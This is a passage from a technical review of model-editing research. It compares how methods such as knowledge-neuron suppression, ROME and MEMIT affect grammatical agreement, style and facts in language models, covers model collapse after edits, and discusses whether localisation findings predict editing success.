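These shifts in probability seldom changed which word BERT rated more probable. The reported effect is the change in a word's probability divided by the smaller of its probabilities before and after suppression, so a word whose probability halves scores −100%. Suppose BERT gives "those" a probability of 0.30 before "horses" and "that" a probability of 0.001. If suppression halves the first and doubles the second, the effects are −100% and +100%, but "those" is still 75 times as probable as "that". BERT's accuracy at choosing the grammatical word fell from 100% to 94.8% in the main set of sentences, and by between 2.0 and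 2.7 percentage points in three related sets.

Editing knowledge neurons is also an unreliable way to change facts. Niu and colleagues cite results from *Editing Large Language Models* (2023), in which the method's reliability on the CounterFact set was 1.66% for GPT-J and 47.86% for T5-XL. On ZsRE, another collection of facts, the figures were 11.34% and 22.51%, respectively. These results are not directly comparable with the 5.2% for grammar, because the models differ and a factual edit is meant to install a particular new answer, whereas the grammar experiment only removes a neuron's contribution. In both cases, though, the selected neurons influence the answer but do not fully determine it.

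### How localised grammar and facts are

Niu and colleagues also asked whether the search narrows grammar down to a few neurons as well as it does facts. On the first two of their three measures, higher values mean that the prompts have more in common. The first is the number of neurons that pass the initial threshold of being shared by at least 70% of the prompts. The second is the final threshold, after it is adjusted to leave two to five neurons.

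The third measure is their own and needs no threshold. They treat the attribution scores of all neurons for one prompt as a vector, scale it to length 1, and combine the vectors for n prompts into a matrix whose largest singular value is σ₁. The similarity is

R² = (σ₁² − 1) / (n − 1)

The similarity is 1 if all the vectors point in the same direction (σ₁² = n) and 0 if they are all perpendicular (σ₁² = 1). For two prompts whose vectors have a positive cosine c, σ₁² is 1 + c, so the similarity is c. The similarity measures how consistent the attribution pattern is across prompts, not how few neurons it involves. A pattern spread evenly over thousands of neurons would also score 1 if every prompt produced it.

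The table gives the lowest and highest values for determiner-noun agreement and for 34 factual relations, such as a person's employer or a country's capital.

| Model | Material | Neurons at the 70% threshold | Final threshold | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | Grammar | 1.86–9.79 | 0.62–0.78 | 0.55–0.67 |
| BERT | Facts | 0.17–28.99 | 0.52–0.96 | 0.21–0.87 |
| GPT-2 | Grammar | 0.06–1.32 | 0.45–0.62 | 0.15–0.24 |
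| GPT-2 | Facts | 1.54–42.13 | 0.65–0.95 | 0.27–0.76 |
| LLaMA-2 | Grammar | 3.38–4.93 | 0.44–0.48 | 0.24–0.48 |
| LLaMA-2 | Facts | 0.04–18.10 | 0.36–0.80 | 0.16–0.80 |

Niu and colleagues describe the results for grammar and facts as comparable, and they present the figures for BERT in their main text. BERT's values for grammar fall within the range for facts, but that range is so wide that almost any phenomenon would fit. The same is true of LLaMA-2. In GPT-2, however, agreement scored below every factual relation on all three measures. The results from two of the three models therefore support the claim that the search localises grammar as well as it does facts.

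In BERT, the neurons for both facts and grammar were mostly in the top layers. Dai and colleagues had already observed this for facts, but some earlier research had placed syntax in lower layers than meaning. Niu and colleagues infer that being near the top does not distinguish factual neurons from others.

None of these measures shows whether grammar and facts use the same neurons, because two groups of neurons could be equally small and lie in the same layers without sharing any. *Darkness Visible* (Balogh, 2026) provides some evidence. It applied Dai and colleagues' method to 20 factual prompts in the last MLP layer of the smallest GPT-2. Eight neurons each came up for 16 to 19 of the prompts, although the answers included words as different as "Paris" and "Jupiter". Niu and colleagues also list four of the eight for agreement in the same model, three for masculine pronouns and one for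 singular verbs.

This overlap may arise because the attribution method picks out neurons that strongly influence almost any prediction, so a search will find some of them whatever the prompts are about. The four neurons need not store both facts and grammar. When Balogh set the 20 highest-scoring neurons for each factual prompt to zero, the probability of the correct answer rose by an average of 8.0 percentage points. It should have fallen if those neurons stored the answer. Balogh argues that they are instead control points that push the prediction towards common function words such as "the" and "in". This evidence comes from only one layer of one small model.

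### Editing agreement with ROME

Niu and colleagues also used ROME on GPT-2 XL to change "are" to "is" after "The authors near the taxi drivers". The edited model also wrote "is" after "The authors near the dancers", but it still wrote "are" after "The pilots near the taxi drivers" and "The pilots near the dancers". Niu and colleagues take this as a sign that ROME only changes the association between particular tokens.

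ROME's design makes this outcome likely, because its key comes from the subject, "The authors", so a sentence about pilots should receive less of the change. This is what an editor wants when changing a fact. The agreement edit successfully changed the verb after "the authors" in the one new context shown and left another subject alone, but it failed to change the rule that plural subjects take plural verbs.

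One edit tested on three further prompts is also too little evidence to tell how often ROME would behave this way on grammar. The larger tests of ROME in the same paper are about facts, and in those the edited models often answered incorrectly when the prompt used a synonym or reversed the subject and object.

### Causal traces for agreement

Meng and colleagues used causal tracing on facts and found an early site, where middle MLP layers act at the subject, and a late site, where attention acts at the end of the prompt. Niu and colleagues used the same method on agreement in GPT-2 XL and could not distinguish two sites. When they averaged over many sentences, the two-site pattern was absent for determiner-noun agreement. For subject-verb agreement, attention had its strongest effect at around layer 25 and the MLP layers at layers 30 to 35, the reverse of the order Meng and colleagues found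 for facts.

Niu and colleagues argue that this is not a difference between grammar and facts, because many factual traces also lack the two sites. In one of Meng and colleagues' examples, the MLP layers have an effect at both sites. But when Niu and colleagues recalculated the average over many facts, the effects of MLP and attention did separate, with only a weaker MLP effect at the late site. So individual facts vary, but the typical fact still looks different from the typical case of agreement. Part of that difference may come from the distance between the relevant words. In "these gray books", one word separates the determiner from the noun the model has to predict, whereas a factual prompt usually has several words between the subject and the answer.

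### The conclusion and how far it extends

Niu and colleagues call the knowledge neuron thesis "at best, an oversimplification". They conclude that MLP weights store complex token expression patterns, which do not amount to knowledge of language or facts. They also suggest that one mechanism may underlie both grammar and factual recall, and that researchers need to study complete circuits, including attention, to understand it.

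Niu and colleagues' most detailed evidence comes from BERT, a small model of an older type. The results for the other models are less uniform. In GPT-2, suppressing the neurons for singular verbs made singular verbs less probable and hardly affected plural ones. The effects were weaker in LLaMA-2, which they attribute to each neuron mattering less in a larger model. For all these phenomena, they collected neurons that came up often and then checked manually which of them changed the model's behaviour. This procedure can establish that some neurons affect grammar, but it gives little evidence of how much of a model's grammar depends on them.

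### Correcting agreement from simple examples

The experiments so far made a model's grammar worse in order to study it, but Hewitt, Chen and colleagues (2024) tried to improve it in *Model Editing with Canonical Examples*. They gave a model one simple sentence for each behaviour they wanted and tested it on more complicated text. One of their six datasets contains rare verbs that models often conjugate wrongly. The training sentence might be "The pilots screen incoming flight data", with "screens" as the wrong alternative, and the test sentence might be "The author that likes the assistants screens new documentaries frequently". A model passes if it makes the correct form at least 16 times as probable as the wrong one. Other datasets cover countries' capitals, companies' chief executives, and the choice between "he" and "she" after a job title, where the aim is to make the two pronouns about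 equally probable.

Hewitt and colleagues tested MEMIT, which extends ROME to make many edits at once, on a model with 6.9 billion weights from the open Pythia family. They allowed the model's average prediction loss on ordinary text to rise by at most 0.01%. In one condition, they gave MEMIT only the text of the training sentence and its continuation. In the other, they also marked the subject of the edit, as the method's designers intended. The table shows the percentage-point change in the success rate.

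| Task | Text only | Subject marked |
|---|---|---|
| Capitals | +2.7 | +21.0 |
| Chief executives | +1.7 | +21.8 |
| Pronouns after job titles | +7.3 | +32.2 |
| Verb agreement | +1.2 | −0.2 |

Marking the subject made MEMIT far more effective on every task in the table except agreement. Hewitt and colleagues say only that syntax lies outside the method's intended use, but the test sentences suggest a more specific reason. For capitals, chief executives and pronouns, the test text mentions the same country, company or job as the training sentence. For agreement, the verb stays the same, but the subject can change from "the pilots" to "the author". If MEMIT attaches the new value to "the pilots", the edit won't affect a sentence about an author. Similarly, ROME's edit for "The authors" didn't affect "The pilots".

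MEMIT changed the preference for the pronoun "she" after "The nurse said" more than it changed the two kinds of fact, although this preference is not an encyclopedic fact. The method's success seems to depend on whether the target is an association with one particular subject or a regularity that holds across subjects. Many facts are associations with one subject, and many rules of grammar hold across subjects, so a difference in the method's success can look like a difference between knowledge and language.

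Ordinary training did improve agreement across subjects. Hewitt and colleagues trained GPT-J, which has 6 billion weights, with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a form of fine-tuning that learns a small correction to each chosen weight matrix. When they allowed the loss on ordinary text to rise by up to 0.1%, the success rate for agreement rose by 31.7 points from 54.5%, compared with gains of 10.9 points for capitals and 16.0 for chief executives. Under a stricter limit of 0.01%, agreement gained only 6.2 points, while capitals gained 11.1 and chief executives 16.6. Each task has its own pass mark, so the gains are only roughly comparable. They applied LoRA to MLP matrices, the part of the model that MEMIT also edits, so changes to MLP weights can improve agreement for new subjects, even though writing in one association at a time did not.

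### Interventions on grammar in more recent models

A limited search of the literature up to October 2026 found no direct replication of Niu and colleagues' experiments and no study that used ROME or a similar method to edit grammar in a newer model. The closest recent work changes the model's activations while it runs and leaves its weights unchanged.

Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues (2025), in *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units*, studied seven models with between 1.5 and 7.2 billion weights. Their "units" are single numbers in the hidden states, not MLP neurons. For each of BLiMP's 67 sets, they used half of the sentence pairs to find the 1% of units whose values differed most between grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. They then set these units to zero and tested the model on the other half. Accuracy fell by 7.61 points on average, compared with 1.68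 points for randomly chosen units. The average drop was 20.91 points for a Gemma model and only 0.76 for a DeepSeek model. In GPT-2 XL, 1% is 768 units, so setting hundreds of units to zero left most grammatical choices unchanged in most of these models. This agrees with the finding that removing one neuron from BERT reversed few of its choices.

Kryvosheieva and colleagues' results differ from Niu and colleagues' on whether determiner-noun agreement uses the same components in both directions. Niu and colleagues' search found different neurons in BERT depending on whether the model had to predict the determiner or the noun. Kryvosheieva and colleagues compared pairs that differ in the determiner with pairs that differ in the noun, and found that the units identified from each set overlapped by 86.05%. The methods may explain the difference. Kryvosheieva and colleagues recorded activations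 at the last token of a complete sentence, where a unit can respond to an error anywhere in the sentence. Niu and colleagues' attribution method measures how much a neuron contributes to the prediction of one word.

Units for different kinds of agreement also overlapped more with each other (15.26% to 23.17%) than with units for other areas of grammar (5.72% to 8.23%). Unrelated word associations would not obviously produce this grouping. To check whether the units respond specifically to grammar, Kryvosheieva and colleagues replaced nouns or verbs in correct sentences with others of similar length and frequency, which changed the meaning but left the grammar intact. The units that responded to these replacements overlapped with the agreement units by 13.33%, not far below the overlap between different kinds of agreement, so the agreement units are only partly separate from those that respond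 to changes in wording and meaning.

A much smaller intervention can reverse a model's grammatical preference if it includes attention. Yao, Boguraev and colleagues studied how a Pythia model with 1 billion weights chooses between "is" and "are" after phrases such as "The key to the cabinet" in *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026). They identified ten MLP neurons that process number at the subject, one attention head (a separately computed part of an attention layer) that carries this information to the end of the phrase, and eight neurons that then affect the choice of verb. They ran the model on "The key to the cabinet" but replaced these components' activations with those from "The keys to the cabinet".

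Yao and colleagues measured the preference as the difference between the log probabilities of the two verb forms, averaged over 192 sentence pairs. Normally, the difference was +3.48, favouring the form that matches the subject. After the replacement, it was −2.29, so the model on average preferred the wrong form. Changing the subject noun would have given −3.48, so the 18 neurons and the attention head accounted for 83% of the full effect. The figure was between 78% and 89% for three other sentence structures and for sentences from Wikipedia. The researchers found these components in one kind of sentence, so their influence on the others suggests something more general than a link between particular words.

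Replacing the activation of the attention head alone moved the preference to −1.25, which reversed it on average. This supports Niu and colleagues' view that research on MLP neurons alone misses an important part of the process. The result doesn't directly explain why suppressing Niu and colleagues' plural neuron overturned so few choices, since Yao and colleagues used a different model and replaced activations with those for the opposite grammatical number instead of setting them to zero. They also chose some of the neurons by hand and removed redundant ones, and they say other components carry part of the agreement signal.

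The list of components also applies to only one stage of the model's training. After about 2,000 of 143,000 training steps, the model already chose the correct verb in 99.0% of pairs, but it relied mainly on two attention heads other than the one in the final circuit. By step 18,000, the final circuit's head had become the most important. Accuracy stayed high during this change, so even two versions of the same model that follow the same rule could need edits in different places.

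## Changes in style and fluency, intended and unintended

An edit can change a model's writing without making it ungrammatical. Some researchers have changed a model's formality, politeness or apparent personality on purpose. Others set out to edit only facts and found that the model wrote worse afterwards. Together, these experiments can show whether a model's knowledge and its language can be changed independently.

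### Switching off the neurons for a style

Lai, Hangya and Fraser (2024), in *Style-Specific Neurons for Steering LLMs in Text Style Transfer*, steered an 8-billion-parameter LLaMA-3 model as it rewrote sentences in another style. They covered formality, politeness, toxicity, sentiment, political leaning, and Shakespearean versus modern English. An existing method for finding style neurons returned nearly the same neurons for both styles in a pair, with an overlap of almost 95% for Democratic and Republican texts. The researchers therefore listed the most active MLP neurons for each style and kept only those that appeared on just one of the two lists. During rewriting, they set the neurons for the original style to zero and left the weights unchanged.

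A classifier checked whether the result had the new style. Fluency was measured by the perplexity GPT-2 assigned to the text, where lower is better.

| Rewriting | New style achieved, before (%) | After (%) | Perplexity, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Informal to formal | 80.0 | 80.5 | 93 | 104 |
| Formal to informal | 11.2 | 13.6 | 88 | 97 |
| Impolite to polite | 79.5 | 80.1 | 105 | 127 |
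| Polite to impolite | 14.8 | 19.4 | 92 | 105 |

The gains were small, and the text became less fluent because the model tended to string together words typical of the new style. Suppressing the neurons for the new style instead cut the success rate for polite rewriting from 79.5% to 65.5%, so these neurons influence style. When Lai and colleagues also changed how the model picks each word, it had better style accuracy and fluency than the unmodified model in all twelve directions they tested.

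It is harder to tell whether the content stayed the same. Lai and colleagues compared vector representations of the original and rewritten sentences, but this measure gives high scores to copied sentences. The unmodified model returned 34% of polite sentences unchanged when it was supposed to make them impolite. The measure also gives low scores to good rewrites. For example, "Sorry about that" and "I apologize for the inconvenience caused" have a similarity of only 0.447.

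The examples show changes in content that such a score can miss. The modified model turned "It's hot, open the window" into "Do you mind if I open the window?", which changes who will open it and drops the reason. It also described a "super dry" slice of food as "moist", so changing the sentiment reversed the claim. The experiments tested only rewriting, where the original sentence supplies the content, so they don't show whether the model would still answer factual questions as before.

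### Editing a personality

Mao, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Editing Personality for Large Language Models*, applied knowledge-editing methods to opinions. An edit names a topic, such as the band Coldplay, and one of three personality traits: extraversion, agreeableness or neuroticism. The edited model should express that trait when asked its opinion of Coldplay, and answer as before on other topics. GPT-4 wrote the example opinions for 2,000 topics.

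Two of the methods, MEND and SERAC, required training. MEND uses an auxiliary network to turn one example into a weight update, while SERAC keeps the original weights and adds a separate small model for edited topics. Both scored higher than prompting when Mao and colleagues measured the probability that the edited models assigned to the prepared opinions. But SERAC could not produce fluent text, and MEND often failed to. Even among the coherent answers from the MEND-edited Llama-2-7B chat model, a classifier found the intended trait in only 29.8%, slightly below the one-third expected from picking one of the three traits at random. With worked examples in the prompt instead, the figure was 72.0%.

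These personality edits change content as well as tone. In the dataset, the extraverted opinion of the French city of Arras is a recommendation of its history and culture, while the neurotic one is that even beautiful places don't always bring happiness. After an edit towards neuroticism, a model's answer about Justin Bieber included the remark that many people are more successful than he is, which is close to a factual claim. Mao and colleagues distinguish their task from style transfer, which is supposed to preserve content. They checked for side effects on opinions about other topics but did not test facts about the edited topic.

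Some personality changes are also harder than others. *Probing then Editing Response Personality of Large Language Models* (2025) tested edits towards one trait while the prompt specified another, and found that success varied considerably across six combinations.

### Measuring damage to language

The usual tests of a factual edit can miss damage to the model's writing. *The Mirage of Model Editing* (2025) points out that these tests often supply the correct answer's tokens as input while the model generates, and cut off its output at the length of that answer. If the correct answer is "Rome", a model that writes "Rome" followed by gibberish can therefore be scored as correct.

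Meng and colleagues added a fluency score that detects repetition. It is based on the entropy of the text's two-word and three-word sequences:

H = −Σ f(g) · log₂ f(g)

Here f(g) is the fraction of sequences in the text that are g. If a text repeats a single word, all its two-word sequences are the same and the entropy H is 0. If it has eight different sequences that are equally frequent, H is 3. But a text of random words also has high entropy, so a high H does not guarantee that the text makes sense.

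Yang, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *The Butterfly Effect of Model Editing*, proposed perplexity as a warning sign instead. For a text of N tokens, it is

PPL = exp(−(1/N) · Σ log p(tᵢ))

where p(tᵢ) is the probability the model gives to the i-th token after reading the ones before it. A perplexity of 68 means that the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 68 equally probable tokens. In one comparison, an edit that changed the maker of the product Motion from Apple to Microsoft left GPT-2 XL with an entropy score of 612, not far below the 643 after a harmless edit. Its perplexity was 6,275, compared with 68 after the harmless edit. The locality test gave the wrong verdict on both, passing the ruined model and failing the healthy one.

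Perplexity rises when an edit damages a model generally, but it may barely change when the damage is confined to one construction. Suppose plural determiners make up one token in 200, and an edit divides their probability by ten. The average loss rises by log(10)/200, or about 0.012, which raises a perplexity of 68.4 to 69.2. Few people would notice this increase, although the model would be much worse at predicting plural determiners.

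Minimal pairs could detect such a loss if an experimenter scored the model on each of BLiMP's 67 sets before and after the edit and compared the changes. In Niu and colleagues' experiments, by contrast, agreement was the target of the edit.

### Errors in longer passages

In *Long-form evaluation of model editing*, Rosati, Gonzales and colleagues (2024) asked edited models to write paragraphs about the edited subject and a closely related one, such as the Eiffel Tower and the Champ de Mars, the park where it stands. Students rated the passages on a seven-point scale, but their agreement was only 0.348, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. They rated text from a Llama-2 chat model edited with ROME lower than text from the unedited model on most measures.

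An automatic rater gave similar results on a larger sample. After a ROME edit, the average rating for naturalness fell from 6.9 to 6.2 for Llama-2 and from 5.4 to 4.4 for GPT-J. The average rating for agreement with previously true facts about the subject fell from 3.5 to 1.9 for Llama-2 and from 2.3 to 1.5 for GPT-J. Llama-2's writing thus remained fairly natural while much of the factual content around the edit changed.

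Rosati and colleagues also read 200 of the lowest-rated samples. Models edited with ROME or MEMIT sometimes left out the spaces between words. Names changed spelling within a passage, from "Delon" to "Deloy" to "Deloyg", and "Boston" appeared where a profession belonged. One ROME-edited model described the composer Benedetto Marcello as a jazz musician whose parents were surnamed Jazz.

The last error suggests that the edit attached the word "jazz" to Marcello without restricting it to his kind of music. *A Comprehensive Study of Knowledge Editing for Large Language Models* (2024) notes that edited models often produce the new answer whenever they encounter the subject. This fits with ROME's key representing the subject without any relation, and gives some support to Niu and colleagues' view that ROME changes associations between tokens. But a sentence that gives someone the surname Jazz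 is grammatical, so the error does not show that the edit damaged the model's grammar.

### Collapse after a single edit

Yang and colleagues applied every CounterFact edit separately to a fresh copy of the model and counted a perplexity above 1,000 as collapse. ROME edits caused collapse in 77 cases for GPT-2 XL, 85 for GPT-J and 21 for Llama-2-7B, less than 0.4% of the edits in each model. The worst edit to GPT-J raised its perplexity from 50 to about 184,000. After that edit, the model's score on choosing the better of two ways to do an everyday task fell from 75% to 52%, where guessing gives 50%, and it could no longer predict the last word of any test passage.

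Most of these edits in the two GPT models concerned a subject with a one-word name at the start of the prompt, as in "Minecraft, created by". The same group, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Collapse of LLMs in Model Editing*, traced the collapse to a mismatch in ROME's code. In the denominator of the update, the code combined the averaged key k∗ with a second key, kᵘ, taken from the prompt without added context:

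(C⁻¹k∗)ᵀkᵘ

The two keys are usually similar. But in a GPT model, the first token of a text cannot receive information from any other token, and its key is very different from the keys of the same word later in a text. The denominator then comes close to zero. In GPT-2 XL, its average size was 0.04 in the cases that collapsed and 9.60 in ordinary ones.

In the two-dimensional example from earlier, k∗ is (1, 0), C is the identity matrix, and the edit should add (−1, 1) to the output for k∗. If kᵘ is (0.004, 1), the denominator is 0.004 instead of 1, and the update becomes 250 times as large. The output for kᵘ still changes by exactly (−1, 1), so the edit works on the bare prompt. But the output for the unrelated key (0.8, 0.6) becomes (−199.2, 200.6), and later layers receive values far outside their normal range.

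When Yang and colleagues used the averaged key throughout, the highest perplexity among GPT-2 XL's problem cases fell from 26,085 to 71, close to the original 69. At first, only 5.2% of these edits succeeded, because the test prompts began with the subject. When the researchers put random text before the test prompts, all of the edits succeeded, although only 16.9% carried over to paraphrases. They could therefore install the same new answers without ruining the model's language, at least for prompts with text before the subject.

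Ordinary edits did little harm even with the original code. The worst of 1,000 such edits raised GPT-2 XL's perplexity from 69 to 74. A factual edit can therefore leave the model's prediction of ordinary text almost unchanged, though it might still damage a particular grammatical construction without much effect on perplexity.

### Damage from many edits

Long sequences of edits are a harder test because each edit starts from weights that earlier edits have changed. Yang and colleagues ran two sequences of 107 edits on Llama-2-7B, whose original perplexity was 37. One sequence used the problem cases from their single-edit experiments, and the other used ordinary cases. The table gives the final perplexity.

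| Method | Ordinary edits | Problem cases |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning with a limit on weight change | 2,170 | 2,120 |
| MEND | 44,600 | 40,700 |
| ROME | 37.5 | 119 billion |
| MEMIT | 99.8 | 68,500 |

ROME barely affected perplexity in the ordinary sequence, while fine-tuning and MEND ruined the model in both sequences. A low perplexity can also mean that a method changed the model too little. On the problem cases, MEMIT left GPT-2 XL's perplexity at 73, but only 23 of the 107 edits succeeded.

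*Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (Gupta, Rao and Anumanchipalli, 2024) extended the sequences to 1,000 randomly chosen edits. With ROME, GPT-J first lost earlier edits and general abilities gradually, then lost nearly everything after a single further edit. This sudden loss came after 100 to 1,000 edits, depending on the sequence. The edits that disabled the model moved the layer's weights about 400 times as far as normal edits did.

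Gupta and colleagues also tested the model on four language tasks as they edited it, including judging whether sentences are acceptable English. Performance on all four declined gradually and then collapsed at the same time. The acceptability task is the closest any of these experiments comes to measuring grammar after factual edits. But judging sentences is a different skill from writing them correctly, and a model can fail the task because it no longer follows the prompt.

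The sudden collapse seems to have had the same cause as the collapses after single edits. *Rebuilding ROME* (2024) found that using one kind of key throughout prevented the sudden collapse in GPT-J. The gradual decline needs another explanation, which may be the growth of the weight matrix that Xu and colleagues observed.

### Methods that limit the damage

Xu and colleagues avoid this growth by multiplying the weight matrix W by an orthogonal matrix R instead of adding to it. An orthogonal matrix rotates or reflects vectors without changing their lengths, so RW has the same overall magnitude as W. It also has the same condition number, the ratio of a matrix's largest singular value to its smallest nonzero one, which measures how unevenly the matrix stretches vectors. They report that their method kept 95.73% of the models' abilities after a sequence of edits, across three models and four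 general tasks.

A random rotation would preserve magnitude but send the layer's outputs in directions that later layers cannot use. Xu and colleagues therefore choose the rotation that best fits the new answers while keeping the outputs for a sample of other keys close to their old values.

*ManiEdit* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) edits long passages instead of single triples. The method penalises changes in directions that ordinary text uses heavily, and steers each update away from directions used by earlier edits. After 500 edits, performance stayed within 1% to 2% of the original on most of six general tasks, while the comparison methods collapsed within 100 to 200 edits. These results suggest that many facts can be changed without severe damage. However, scores on general tasks would give little sign that a model had lost one grammatical construction or become slightly more formal.

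### Whether the damage points to shared storage

A factual edit can destroy a model's grammar even if facts and grammar use separate weights. An MLP layer processes every token, so a very large change to its weights, like those behind ROME's collapses, can disrupt all later computation. Such damage therefore does not show that facts and grammar are stored together.

A selective change would be stronger evidence. Suppose that editing a model's knowledge of Canada's capital made it worse at determiner-noun agreement, even in sentences that don't mention Canada, but didn't change its scores on the other BLiMP sets. If random weight changes of the same size had no such effect, this would suggest that the edit altered weights used for both the fact and this kind of agreement. A consistent shift towards formal language after a factual edit would be similar evidence that facts and style share weights.

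Two brief searches for studies that compared grammar scores before and after factual edits found none that reported a selective change. Rosati and colleagues describe missing spaces, which are a specific error of form, but they drew these examples from a sample chosen for its low ratings and did not test whether other aspects of form stayed intact. The missing spaces could easily be part of a more general breakdown.

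### Style from training documents

Fine-tuning on synthetic documents could change style more directly, because the model learns to predict every token in the documents, including those unrelated to the new fact. If 20 tokens of a 500-token encyclopedia article state the fact, the other 480 still train the model to write like an encyclopedia. Thousands of such articles would repeat that style far more often than any single statement of the fact. Adding news reports, letters and conversations should reduce the shift towards one style, though a language model that writes all of them may leave its own habits in each.

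There is some evidence that models can learn a fact together with the form in which they encounter it. Gupta and colleagues edited facts using questions such as "Who was the architect of Villa Kampen?" and then asked the model to complete "The architect of Villa Kampen is". When the edit worked for the question, the model still failed to complete the statement correctly about 70% of the time. This shows that the new answer depended on the format, but not that the edit changed the model's style elsewhere.

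To measure a change of style, researchers could train two copies of a model on sets of documents that differ only in whether they assume Canada's capital is Rome or Ottawa. They would then ask both copies and the original model casual questions on unrelated topics. If both copies answered more formally than the original, the documents' style would be responsible, since only one copy had learned a new fact. If only the copy trained on the Rome documents changed its tone, the new fact would be the more likely cause.

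## Whether a shared editing method shows a shared mechanism

Methods designed for changing facts can also change agreement between words. Niu and colleagues see this as a reason to think that a language model handles facts and grammar in the same way. Their argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. The same methods edit facts and grammar to the same degree.
2. If so, the model handles both by one mechanism.
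3. So the model handles both by one mechanism.

They say that the second premise "stands to reason", but they offer the conclusion only as a hypothesis. They write in the introduction that editing knowledge and linguistic patterns in the same way "could indicate" shared mechanisms, and in the discussion that the two abilities "may follow" the same one.

The answer also depends on what counts as one mechanism. If sharing a mechanism only means depending on attention and MLP layers, then almost everything a transformer does shares one. The claim is more interesting if it means that facts and grammar go through the same sequence of steps, or use the same neurons and attention heads. Niu and colleagues' term "functional mechanism" suggests that they mean the steps, although most of their measurements concern neurons and layers.

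### Whether the methods work equally well

Suppressing a knowledge neuron seldom reversed BERT's choice of determiner, and edits to knowledge neurons often fail on facts too. Because the similarity is mostly that the method works poorly on both, it gives little reason to think that facts and linguistic patterns share a mechanism.

ROME does much better on facts. Niu and colleagues tested it on three sets of 234 to 703 facts each, and it succeeded on the edited prompt in at least 96% of cases in GPT-2 XL and 100% in LLaMA-2. For grammar, they report only one edit, to a sentence about authors, and no success rate. Hewitt and colleagues come closest to a direct comparison. They found that MEMIT improved a model's answers about capitals but not its grammatical agreement.

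The neurons for facts and grammar lie in the same upper layers of BERT, but this is not evidence that the two sets share any neurons. Two groups of four neurons picked at random from a layer's 3,072 would have about a 0.5% chance of sharing any.

### Whether equal success would show one mechanism

Even if the methods worked equally well, the second premise would still be doubtful. ROME searches for a vector that makes a chosen string probable after a chosen prompt, and this search does not depend on how the model arrived at its original answer.

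Suppose, as a simplification, that each component of a model adds its own points to a token's score. Component A puts "Ottawa" 3 points ahead of "Rome" after "The capital of Canada is", and a separate component B puts "are" 3 points ahead of "is" after "The authors". If the scores are log-odds, the model has about a 95% chance of choosing each original answer over its alternative. An editor then changes a third component, C, so that it adds 5 points to "Rome" after the first prompt and 5 points to "is" after the second. Each new answer is now 2 points ahead, and the model has about an 88% chance of choosing it over the original.

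The same method has worked equally well on a fact and on grammatical agreement, although A and B share nothing. It changed neither A nor B. The model still computes "Ottawa" in A, but the contribution from C outweighs it.

Real edits are more complicated because later layers respond to whatever an edit adds. Even so, the example suggests that a successful edit is weak evidence of a shared mechanism. If an edit would succeed 98% of the time with a shared mechanism and 95% of the time with separate ones, a success should raise someone's confidence in a shared mechanism from 50% to only about 51%. A success would be stronger evidence if the method could work only by changing the parts the model normally uses. Researchers have tested whether existing methods are limited in this way.

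### Comparing traced locations with successful edits

If an edit works by changing a stored fact, it should work best where the model stores that fact. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* tested this on the 28-layer GPT-J, using 652 CounterFact facts that the model already completed correctly. For each fact, the researchers used causal tracing to estimate how much each MLP layer contributes, restoring five neighbouring layers at a time. They then edited the fact with ROME at nine layers, starting from the original model each time.

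They expressed both results as fractions. The tracing effect is the share of the lost probability that restoring the layers brings back. If noise lowers the probability of the right answer from 0.60 to 0.10 and restoration raises it to 0.35, the effect is 0.5. The success of an edit is

(p′ − p) / (1 − p)

where p is the probability of the new answer before the edit and p′ its probability afterwards. An edit that raises it from 0.20 to 0.90 therefore scores 0.875.

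At layer 6, the layer ROME usually edits in GPT-J, the correlation between tracing results and edit success was −0.13, so edits worked slightly less well for facts that tracing located there. At most other layers, the correlation was close to zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variance in edit success, and adding the tracing results raised this only to 94.8%.

Part of the reason may be that ROME's average score was above 96% at every layer tested except the last, which left little variation for tracing to predict. But the result also held for paraphrases, where the layer accounted for only 27.9% of the variation in scores and adding the tracing results raised the figure to 30.3%. Tracing also did not predict success in a separate analysis of 74 facts that it had placed in only a few layers.

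The researchers then changed the editing task to make it more like tracing. One version lowered the probability of the true answer instead of installing a false one, and one might expect this to depend more on where the model stores the fact. With ROME, the tracing results again explained almost no additional variance. The relationship was strongest when they added noise to the subject, as tracing does, and trained the model to give the right answer anyway. Even then, tracing explained at most another 3.2% of the variance.

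The paper's explanation is that an edit in one layer can override information the model has gathered in other layers, much as component C outweighs component A in the example above. This explanation also fits an observation by Benz and colleagues. After an edit to Elon Musk's birthplace, the new answer appeared 15 layers earlier than the old one had.

Another possible explanation is that causal tracing fails to find where the model stores facts. The paper takes a middle position, that tracing shows where hidden states carry information and editing shows where a change can alter the output. On either view, ROME's success at a layer does not confirm that the fact was stored there, because ROME also succeeds at layers where tracing finds little sign of the fact.

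### Niu and colleagues' reply

*Does Localization Inform Editing?* concludes that a better understanding of how a model works may not always help people change its behaviour. Niu and colleagues accept the paper's criticism of causal tracing but reject this conclusion. They think the problem comes from looking only at MLP layers, and expect that an account of the whole circuit, including attention, would show how to control a model better. They acknowledge that research on such circuits was at an early stage and covered only a few tasks.

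The reply is reasonable, since the experiments on GPT-J traced and edited only MLP layers, but it weakens their own argument from shared methods. If MLP layers are only part of the process that produces an answer, changing both facts and grammar by editing those layers is little evidence of whether the rest of the process is shared.

### Edits at randomly chosen places

Including attention does not by itself solve the problem. In *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, Wang and Veitch (2025) asked whether edits to carefully chosen attention heads work better than edits to random ones. They studied truthfulness instead of single facts, using Alpaca-7B, which has 1,024 attention heads, and TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that people often get wrong because of misconceptions.

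Wang and Veitch began with inference-time intervention, an existing method that trains a simple classifier for each attention head to tell from the head's activations whether an answer is true. The method selects the 16 heads with the most accurate classifiers and adds to their outputs a vector pointing from the average activation for false answers to the average for true ones. Wang and Veitch scored the resulting answers for truthfulness and for informativeness and multiplied the two scores, since a model can avoid falsehoods by saying nothing useful.

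The selected heads did much better than 16 random sets of the same size (p = 1.6 × 10⁻⁸), and many of the random sets had no noticeable effect. This may be weaker evidence that the selected heads represent truthfulness than it looks, because the method derives both its choice of heads and its vectors from the same activations. Where a classifier does badly, the vector may be mostly noise, so an edit at that head could fail even if a better vector would have worked.

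Wang and Veitch therefore searched for the best possible edit at each place. They trained a small correction that raises the probability of true answers relative to false ones, and changes a layer's output by

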